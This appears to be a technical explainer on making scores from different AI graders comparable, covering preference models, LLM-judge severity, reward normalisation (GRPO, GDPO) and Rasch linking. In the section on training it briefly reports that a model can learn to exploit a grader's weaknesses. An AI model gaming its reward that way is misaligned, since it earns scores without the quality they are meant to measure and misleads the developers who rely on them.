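# Making different graders' scores comparable with a preference model, and what the preference data costs

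## Graders, scores and pairwise preferences

In the training and testing of AI systems, a grader is anything that gives a response a score. The systems here are mostly language models, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer a written request (the prompt) with a written response. Developers usually run several graders at once, and the graders' scores have different zeros, different units and often different meanings. Adding a pass from an automatic test, a 4 out of 5 from a person and a 0.7 from a second language model would therefore give a meaningless total. One way to put such scores on a single scale is a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and predicts which of two responses a user will prefer. Collecting those choices takes time and money, and sometimes a cheaper method works as well.

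### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code-based, model-based and human ones. In one of its examples, an AI system has to fix a security hole that opens when a program's password field is empty. A unit test, a short piece of code that checks one behaviour of a program, submits an empty password and gives a 1 if the repaired program refuses it and a 0 if it doesn't. Such tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle, because they can fail a good solution that the test's writer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the benchmark marked it as a failure.

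Unit tests can't show whether the repaired code is also readable, so the same example uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the response against a rubric (a written list of criteria). In Anthropic's customer-service example, the criteria include whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. LLM judges can score open-ended work like this, but the same judge can give the same response different scores on different runs, and its developers have to check its scores against human judgments.

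The judge's scores also depend on the scale set in its prompt. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a service the company is now winding down, includes a sample judge that gives 1 to an answer that matches the reference exactly, 0.5 to one that is somewhat similar in meaning and 0 to everything else. The prompt's writer chose 0.5 for a somewhat similar answer, but another developer could have chosen 0.8 for the same answer.

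The most familiar grader is a human rater, who reads a response and scores it, say, from 1 to 5. Anthropic treats human judgement as the gold standard that developers check their LLM judges against, but notes that it is expensive, slow and needs experts.

The remaining kind is the reward model, whose score serves as the reward in training. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers attach a small extra layer to a language model's last internal state, so that the model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. That number has no natural range, and a score such as 2.3 or −7 means little alone. Most reward models learn from comparisons (recorded judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better), and the models trained this way are also preference models. Others learn from different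 labels, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct.

In evaluation, developers use scores to decide which version of a model to ship, or to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The scores don't change the model itself. In training, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Errors in the score therefore matter more in training, because the model drifts towards whatever the grader overrates. OpenAI warns that a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, and suggests looking for cases where the model gets high scores from the LLM judge but poor ratings from human experts.

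### Rating one response, choosing between two

People can judge responses one at a time or in pairs. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, illustrates both with a question about the capital of France. In the first case, an annotator rates a sentence about Paris and the Eiffel Tower 4 out of 5. In the second, the annotator chooses a longer answer with some history over the bare answer "Paris." The annotator needs a private standard of what a 4 looks like to give the rating, but can make the choice just by comparing the two texts.

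That difference is a large part of why developers collect comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's judgements of video clips one to two seconds long. They asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons may not be easier in every domain, and clips of a simulated robot are very different from essays.

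A comparison also doesn't record how close the choice was, or whether both responses were terrible. Some interfaces recover part of this information with a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that has no midpoint, so the grader must favor one response. He reports that in practice almost everyone leaves the grades out of training and uses only a chosen response and a rejected response, storing any ratings separately.

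### Order, offset and unit

Whether two graders' scores can be compared depends on what their scales have in common. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, put temperatures in the same order but differ in offset (the position of the zero) and unit. Water freezes at 0 °C and 32 °F, and a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Comparing the bare numbers would wrongly rank 50 °F above 20 °C, since 50 °F is only 10 °C. Anyone who knows the two constants can correct this by multiplying the Celsius figure by 1.8 and adding 32.

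In the best case, a grader's score equals a + b × quality, where a is the grader's offset and b is the number of points it gives for each unit of quality. Two such graders would rank any set of responses identically, but their scores couldn't be compared until someone worked out how a and b differ between them.

Many graders fall short of the best case. A person's scores from 1 to 5 may only rank the responses. The step from 2 to 3 could cover a much larger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5, and then no choice of a and b converts that person's scores into anyone else's. Averaging such scores is also hard to justify, because an average treats all the steps as equal. A unit test is even cruder, because it only passes or fails each response and doesn't distinguish among those that pass or among those that fail.

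### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons contain order and nothing else, one pair at a time. The Bradley-Terry model gets from there to a numerical scale with a definite unit. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability p of preferring A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people should pick A in about 73% of comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1−p)), which is the log-odds of preferring A, so the scores are measured in units of log-odds.

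*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and notes that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in 2017, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for training reward models on pairwise preferences.

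Hamilton and colleagues collect many derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula. The most important one for a common scale rests on a condition Good proposed in 1955, that the odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, should equal the odds of A over C. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so score differences add up. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A leads C by two, and the model predicts that 88% of people will choose A over C even if nobody has compared them. The main rival, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost identically.

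To train a reward model this way, developers give it both responses from a comparison and compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one point below. Training widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, so a pair the model already ranks correctly with confidence has almost no effect, while a pair it ranks wrongly has a large one. The total loss over all comparisons is smallest when the scores make the recorded choices most probable. Once trained, the model scores single responses.

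The resulting scale has a known unit but no fixed zero. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. For language models, the constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. One could add 5 to the score of every response to a request for a poem, and nothing to the scores of responses to a tax question, without changing the loss. A higher score for the poem than for the tax answer is therefore weak evidence that the poem is better.

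The unit, by contrast, is fixed. Doubling all the scores would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which would not match the recorded choices. But the unit depends on who made those choices. If people are careless or disagree with each other, their choices fall nearer to 50:50 and the fitted scores move closer together, even though the responses are the same. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some carelessness by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in scores. They then rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them in training. This is sensible for the training algorithm, but after rescaling, a difference of one point no longer corresponds to a predicted 73%.

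It is easy to mix rating points and log-odds by accident. Lambert describes a variant of the loss, used for Meta's language model Llama 2, that also took into account how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. In his example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, and the formula subtracts the difference, 3, from the difference in the model's scores. This treats one rating point as equal to one unit of log-odds, which nobody had shown. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

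*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. The guide acknowledges that real data often break these assumptions. The strongest assumption is that a single number determines preferences, since that number has to combine accuracy, tone and length, weighted however the annotators' choices imply.

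### Combining and pooling

Developers who want scores on one scale may have either of two tasks in mind, and the tasks need different information.

When several graders score different qualities of the same response and the developer needs one overall figure, the developer has to combine their results. The repaired login code, for example, has a unit test result and a readability score from the LLM judge. Anthropic mentions that a developer can require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two. Any weighted total sets a trade-off rate, the number of points from one grader that are worth one point from another, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Suppose one repair passes all its tests and gets 3 out of 5 for readability, while another passes 60% of them and gets 4. If the developer adds the raw numbers, the second repair wins by 4.6 to 4. If the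 readability scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 3 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.75, the first wins by 1.5 to 1.35. The winner changes only because rescaling changes the trade-off rate, since a shift in one grader's zero would move both totals equally.

OpenAI's documentation has a small example of the same thing. A model extracts a name and an email address, one grader measures how closely the name matches, another gives 1 or 0 for the email, and the final score is the average. OpenAI explains that the email must be exactly right but the name can be slightly misspelled. Yet under a plain average, a perfect name with a wrong email scores 0.5, and so does a correct email with a name that is nothing like the right one. Users may be equally unhappy with both, but that depends on what users want, which the two graders don't measure, however accurate they are.

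Pooling means ranking responses together when different graders have scored different responses for the same quality. Suppose two people split a thousand customer-service replies between them and rate each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. One is strict and gives a 3 where the other would give a 4. If the developer ranks the replies by rating, those scored by the lenient rater will rank too high. Because only one quality is being scored, the developer doesn't need a trade-off rate, but does need each rater's offset (usually called severity) and unit. These are facts about the raters, and if the raters differ only in these two ways, the developer can estimate them from a batch of replies that both people rate, without asking users for their preferences.

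## Why scores from different graders do not share a scale

Suppose a developer has two responses to the same prompt and two graders, one that scores factuality from 0 to 1 and another that scores clarity from 1 to 10.

| | Factuality (0–1) | Clarity (1–10) | Raw sum | Sum with factuality in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 5 | 5.9 | 95 |
| Response B | 0.60 | 7 | 7.6 | 67 |

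If the developer adds the raw scores, B wins. If the developer first converts the factuality scores to percentages, A wins by a wide margin, even though the responses and the graders are the same.

The two sums trade factuality against clarity at different rates. A leads by 0.30 on factuality and B leads by 2 points on clarity. In the raw sum, the whole factuality scale is worth one point of clarity, so A's lead counts for only 0.3 points. When factuality is expressed as a percentage, the whole scale is worth 100 points of clarity, so A's lead counts for 30. The responses tie when the whole scale is worth about 6.7 points of clarity (2 divided by 0.30), and users' real trade-off rate could be above or below that.

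A third response with 0.95 for factuality and 8 for clarity would beat both A and B in any units, because both of its scores are higher. The choice of units affects the winner only when the graders rank the responses differently.

These two graders measure different qualities, so it is unsurprising that their scores don't match. But graders that score the same quality, with the same rubric and range of marks, can also give scores that are far apart. Several studies from 2026 measured these gaps.

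### Severity and version changes

The most detailed measurements come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Sunkavalli had 12 language models from four providers score the same 977 Portuguese essays, which students had written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored each essay three times, giving up to 200 points for each of the exam's five competencies, for a total between 0 and 1000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

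The human reference score for each essay came from a public essay-correction website. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge, averaging 30 points above the reference, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, averaging 189 points below. The other ten judges averaged between 23 and 148 points below. The websites published one score per essay and no information about who gave it, so lenient human markers could account for part of the 189 points. The 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the reference, so lenient human marking can't explain it.

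To measure such gaps among people, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each marked independently. The two raters' average scores differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set of essays. The average scores of the 11 judges still available spanned 15 to 33% of the range. Eleven graders will usually spread more widely than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

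A judge's severity also depends on its prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

Severity also changed with every model update in the study. Average scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A school that always graded its students' writing with the latest Sonnet would have seen a large drop in scores caused entirely by the new judge. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would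 shift and agreement would not. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed.

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, in which a rater's general impression of an essay influences the scores for separate qualities. An elegant essay might, for example, get extra marks for its argument. Halo matters for any total because adding five such scores counts the same impression several times. The pre-registered comparison suggested that LLM judges show at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared judges' scores on Portuguese essays with people's scores on English ones. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, which seems right because the second comparison was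 an unplanned check on two sets of essays. In a separate test, asking judges to score each competency in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

### Why correlation with people can miss all this

Developers often choose an LLM judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. In Sunkavalli's data, all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 (0.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) had similar correlations, but their average scores were 219 points apart. A developer who picked the judge with the highest correlation would have chosen Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 147 points below the reference.

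The reason is in the formula. For a judge's scores x and a person's scores y on the same responses, the correlation is

r = average of [(x − mean of x) / spread of x] × [(y − mean of y) / spread of y]

where the spread is the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes each grader's offset, and dividing by the spread removes its unit. If the judge's score always equals a + b × the person's score, the correlation is exactly 1 for every a and every positive b. Rank correlations, and the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order, use only the order of the scores and are just as blind to the offset.

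In an example from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), a worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker rates three of them usable and the judge rates none usable.

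Their data show such gaps. They compared 33 judge configurations, built from six families of models with different prompts and training, with 4,501 ratings from American workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. When a worker had given two responses different scores, 25 of the configurations matched the worker's ordering at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half right. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share that judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across configurations.

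Twenty-nine of the 33 configurations gave lower scores on average than the workers did, and the median gap across all 33 was 1.18 points. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 3.23 points. Only one worker rated each response, which makes individual ratings unreliable and lowers the correlations. But random differences between workers should largely cancel in an average over thousands of ratings, so they are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

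### Spread and range

Two graders can also have the same average and still disagree about how many responses pass. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average when it rated responses one at a time. Yet it accepted 17.3 percentage points more of the responses, because its scores were bunched near the pass mark. Llama 3.3 70B gave almost everything the same score. It gave different scores to the two responses in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had distinguished, so adding such a grader's scores to a total is nearly the same as adding a constant.

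Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, describe how the problem looks on a five-point scale. Suppose judge A uses all five scores and judge B uses only 3, 4 and 5. A 3 is then A's middle score and B's worst. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, represents this with thresholds:

P(score of k or more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

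Here θ is the quality of the response, β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones. Judge A has four thresholds to estimate and judge B only two, so Choi and colleagues compare the estimated qualities instead of the thresholds. Their two judges illustrate a pattern that they say occurs among language models, but they don't report how many judges it affects.

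Their measurements do show that correlation reveals little about agreement on actual scores. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, rate news summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.53 for relevance and 0.45 for fluency. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for relevance and −0.33 for fluency.

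Some groups of judges use every score on the scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used summaries from the same collection and 17 smaller open-weight models. They found all five scores in both the human and the model ratings, though in different proportions. Because they pooled the ratings within each group, some individual judges may still have skipped scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which LLM judges avoided both ends of the scale. The choice of scale may also matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

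If a judge avoids extreme scores, its offset changes with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Part of that is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the person marked too harshly, and another grader will tend to score those higher. Two people had marked the English essays, so Sunkavalli could run a fairer test by sorting the essays by one person's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The pattern held in two of the four English sets, was absent in a third and was reversed in the fourth. Where it holds, adding a fixed number of points to a strict judge's scores will not correct them.

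The steps between scores may not even be in order. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models answered ten survey questions about how hateful social media comments were. A scale fitted to the models' answers ranked the comments almost the same way as a scale fitted to people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But on the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide, a higher answer sometimes required a less extreme comment than the answer below it. The models still agreed closely on the violence question, so agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that a 4 means more than a 3.

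### The constant that a preference model leaves open

Preference models avoid some of these problems because they have no rubric scores to misuse. But they have an offset problem of their own, because each prompt's scores include a free constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, allows this constant to be any function of the prompt, so each prompt has its own. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine the constant, because it cancels. A trained model still outputs definite numbers, but their level for each prompt depends on things like the model's starting weights and the details of training.

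Two preference models can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well and still rank responses to different prompts in opposite ways. Here is an invented example with two responses to a request for a poem and two to a tax question:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred poem | 4 | −2 |
| Rejected poem | 3 | −3 |
| Preferred tax answer | 1 | 6 |
| Rejected tax answer | 0 | 5 |

Both models score each preferred response one point above the alternative, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, so they have the same loss. But model 1 scores both poems above both tax answers, and model 2 does the reverse. Averaging the two models' scores would be reasonable for choosing between the poems, since each model contributes a difference of one point. The average would not help determine whether the preferred poem is better than the preferred tax answer. Even within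 a prompt, score differences from two preference models may not be in the same unit, because annotators who choose less consistently produce smaller differences.

One remedy is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If annotators also compared poems with tax answers, the two constants would no longer cancel, and the data would determine the difference between them. The paper argues that such comparisons can improve the annotations, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. But it isn't obvious how a person should choose between a good poem and a good tax answer, so the resulting scale would depend on what the instructions told annotators to consider.

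Even with all the constants tied together, adding the same number to every score would change nothing, so the scale would still have no natural pass mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this matters for routing (choosing which model should handle a request) and for blocking unsafe responses, because both need a probability, and a single Bradley-Terry score isn't one until the developer adds a separate calibration step. Lambert describes the outcome reward model, which avoids this problem. It learns from responses marked correct or incorrect and outputs an estimated probability that a response is correct, so 50% means the same for every prompt. It only works where responses are correct or incorrect, so it couldn't be used for the poem.

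### When the differences matter

Whether any of this affects a decision depends on what the developer does with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Does the offset affect the result? | Does the unit affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, with one grader | No | No |
| Comparing two systems' averages on the same prompts, with one grader | No | Only the size of the gap |
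| Adding the same graders' scores for each response | No | Yes |
| Applying a pass mark | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking responses that different graders scored | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking responses to different prompts by a preference model's scores | Yes | No |

Two systems can be compared safely even with a preference model if both answer every prompt, because each prompt's constant cancels in the difference between their scores. The comparison becomes unreliable if one system skips some prompts or the judge changes version between the two runs.

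Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts a leaderboard that ranks the judges by their agreement with human scores. Correcting for severity swapped some neighbouring judges, but none of the swaps was larger than chance could produce. The test could only have detected large effects.

Differences in severity do the most visible damage when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite. Differences in severity also make pooled rankings unfair. If Llama 3.3, the most lenient judge, marked half the essays and Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, marked the other half, a typical essay in Sonnet 4.6's half would rank level with an essay in Llama 3.3's half that Sonnet 4.6 would have marked 219 points lower.

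When scores are added together, a grader's influence on the total depends on how much its scores vary. In the running example, factuality can change the raw total by at most 1 point and clarity by up to 9, so ranking by the raw total is close to ranking by clarity alone. But if the clarity grader gave almost every response a 7, factuality would decide most of the rankings despite its shorter scale.

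### A short check

A developer can test for these problems before collecting any preferences.

1. **Have every grader score the same responses.** The batch should include weak, average and strong responses, with at least two for each prompt. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 shared essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change took about 100. The whole audit, with more than 110,000 requests to the judges, cost about $460, so for LLM judges this step is cheap.

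2. **Compare means, spreads and ranges.** If two graders score the same quality, a difference in their means is a difference in severity, and the developer should check whether it is the same for weak and strong responses. The lowest and highest scores, and the number of times each score occurs, will expose a grader that uses only part of its scale. If the graders score different qualities, the difference in means has no meaning, but the spreads still show which grader dominates the total. Where there is a pass mark, the developer should also compare the share of responses that each grader passes.

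3. **Change the units and recount the winners.** The developer multiplies one grader's scores by 10 or 100, adds up the totals again, and counts the prompts for which a different response now wins. For a preference model, the equivalent test is to add a different random number to all the scores for each prompt. Any result that changes depended on constants that the comparisons never determined.

If no decision changes and no pass mark or pooled ranking is involved, the developer can use the scores as they are. If graders of the same quality differ only in severity or spread, the developer can correct their scores using the shared batch alone, by normalisation or by Rasch linking, a statistical method. If the winner changes with the units, as it does for A and B, more scores from the same graders won't help, because the developer needs to know how much clarity users would trade for factuality.

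## Combining graders without preference data

Before paying for comparisons, a developer should check how well the existing scores can be combined without them. Some methods need only arithmetic. Others need a batch of responses that several graders have scored, or a decision about which quality matters more.

### Rescaling by range, spread or rank

The usual first attempt is normalisation, which rescales each grader's scores by their own range or other statistics before adding them. In the running example, response A scores 0.90 for factuality and 5 for clarity, and response B scores 0.60 for factuality and 7 for clarity. Suppose that over a larger batch, factuality scores have a spread of 0.20 and clarity scores have a spread of 1.0.

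| Method | Rescaled score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) | A wins, 1.34 to 1.27 |
| Mean and spread | (score − mean) / spread | B wins by 0.5 (A leads by 1.5 on factuality, B by 2.0 on clarity) |
| Rank | position among the responses, with 1 for the worst | A and B tie, 3 to 3 |

Each method sets a trade-off rate between factuality and clarity without using any data on people's preferences. Range scaling makes the whole factuality scale worth 9 points of clarity, because the clarity scale runs from 1 to 10. Dividing by the spreads makes it worth 5 points. The two responses would tie at a rate of about 6.7 points, so the two methods rank them in opposite orders.

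The rates also depend on factors unrelated to users, such as which responses are in the batch. If the batch contained fewer factual errors, the spread of factuality might be 0.10, and A would lead by 3.0 on factuality and win. Ranks also depend on the batch. Adding a response with 0.70 for factuality and 4 for clarity breaks the tie in A's favour, 5 to 4, because the new response falls between A and B on factuality. Adding one with 0.50 for factuality and 6 for clarity breaks it in B's favour.

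Still, normalisation needs no preference data, and it stops a grader from dominating the total just because its scale is wider. It is a reasonable default when the graders mostly agree on the ranking, or when small errors in the trade-off rate don't matter much.

### Normalisation during training

In training, normalisation runs automatically on every batch, often as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt by converting each reward into an advantage:

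advantage = (reward − group mean) / group spread

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several graders, practitioners commonly add the rewards and then normalise the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can lose information. For example, two responses might each be scored on two pass/fail checks. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so the algorithm treats passing both checks the same as passing one.

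Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − group mean of r₁) / (group spread of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − group mean of r₂) / (group spread of r₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, equal by default. A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the response that passes both checks gets 1.41 and the one that passes a single check gets 0.71.

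Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on calling software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. In the tool-calling test, they rewarded a small Qwen2.5 model for making correct calls and using the required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the spread didn't work as an alternative, because the model then never learned the format.

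In the maths experiment, models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The smallest model solved 29.4% of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, after training with GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before either kind of training, it solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. The paper's claim that GDPO is better in every setting is a little too strong. On a larger model, for example, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five maths tests.

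Because these tests measure the same things that the rewards did, they are good evidence that GDPO trains a model on several targets at once more effectively than GRPO, but they can't show whether users would want the targets weighted equally. In *Two is better than one*, for example, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for giving answers that agreed with its other answers and for wording them confidently. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. GDPO removed that imbalance, but they still had to choose the weights, and picked 0.5 for each.

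Developers of image generators have used GDPO too. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with PickScore, a public preference model that mostly reflects visual appeal, and with a checklist of what the prompt asked for. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. With both rewards under GDPO, the checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. But GDPO beat a fixed weighted sum of the same two rewards in only 51.3% of direct comparisons, a margin that chance could easily produce on 1,000 test prompts. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using both rewards, and GDPO mainly saved the work of tuning the weights.

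### Side effects of dividing by the spread

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses in a group, dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. If A and B were the only responses in a group, GDPO with equal weights would therefore give each one win of the same size, so they would tie however large A's lead in factuality was.

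In larger groups too, when all the responses to a prompt get nearly the same reward, dividing by the spread enlarges whatever differences remain, including random ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the training update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The division can also cancel a developer's attempt to keep a minor reward small. Multiplying the reward by 0.01 shrinks its spread by the same factor, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that normalisation then restores the signal to full size. GDPO avoids this by applying its weights after normalising.

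GDPO also double-counts a quality, such as elegant prose, that two graders both reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the final normalisation for correlations between rewards. But when combined with GDPO, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but doesn't remove the double counting. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards that the model has already mastered. That may be a sensible way to train, but it makes the trade-off rate depend on training progress.

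Replacing scores with ranks avoids the problems with small differences, but it discards the size of every difference. If a Bradley-Terry model fits well, the difference between two scores for the same prompt is the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, and ranks lose this information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GOPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks. The guide's reason is that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy, but that claim is too strong when the model fits well.

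Normalisation also assumes that all the rewards in a group mean the same thing, which can favour majority preferences. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, describe a majority of users whose responses earn an average reward of 0.8 and a minority, with tastes that are harder to satisfy, whose responses average 0.3. If the shared mean is 0.7, a response that earns 0.5 from a minority user is unusually good for that user, but it gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. Their remedy is to compare each reward with the past mean and spread for users with similar preferences. In a test with four candidate films, a model trained this way picked the film that the user watched next 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. That average covers all users, so it doesn't show how much of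 the gain went to the minority. (They also compare their method with another one abbreviated GDPO, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which is unrelated to the NVIDIA method.)

### Linking graders through shared responses

The same assumption causes trouble when pooling scores, as with the strict and lenient raters who split a batch of customer-service replies. If they split the replies at random, the two halves are about equally good, so normalising each rater's scores removes most of the difference in severity. But if the strict rater gets the worse half, normalising raises the scores of those replies to the level of the better half.

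Shared replies solve this. If both raters score the same 50 replies and the strict one averages 0.8 points lower, the developer can add 0.8 to that rater's other scores. With many raters, several criteria and only a few possible scores, a better tool is the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. Sachdeva and Boudol give it as

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_{k−1} is the probability that the rater gives k − 1. θ is the quality of the response, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the rater, and τ_k the difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. These last four are in log-odds.

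Suppose θ − δ − τ_k is 1 for the step from 3 to 4. When deciding between a 3 and a 4, a rater with severity 0 gives the 4 about 73% of the time, and a rater with severity 1 gives it 50% of the time. The fitting program searches for the values that make the recorded scores most probable. The fitted θ estimates quality with the raters' severity taken out.

The raters must have scored some of the same replies, at least through a chain in which one rater shares replies with a second, who shares others with a third. Without any overlap, the program could add 1 to a rater's severity and 1 to the quality of every reply that the rater scored, and all the probabilities would stay the same. It would then be impossible to tell from the data whether a rater was strict or got bad replies.

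The same method can put LLM judges on a scale set by people. Sachdeva and Boudol started with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties estimated from those ratings and fitted only the severities and thresholds of nine language models. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, which here means they called comments hateful more readily.

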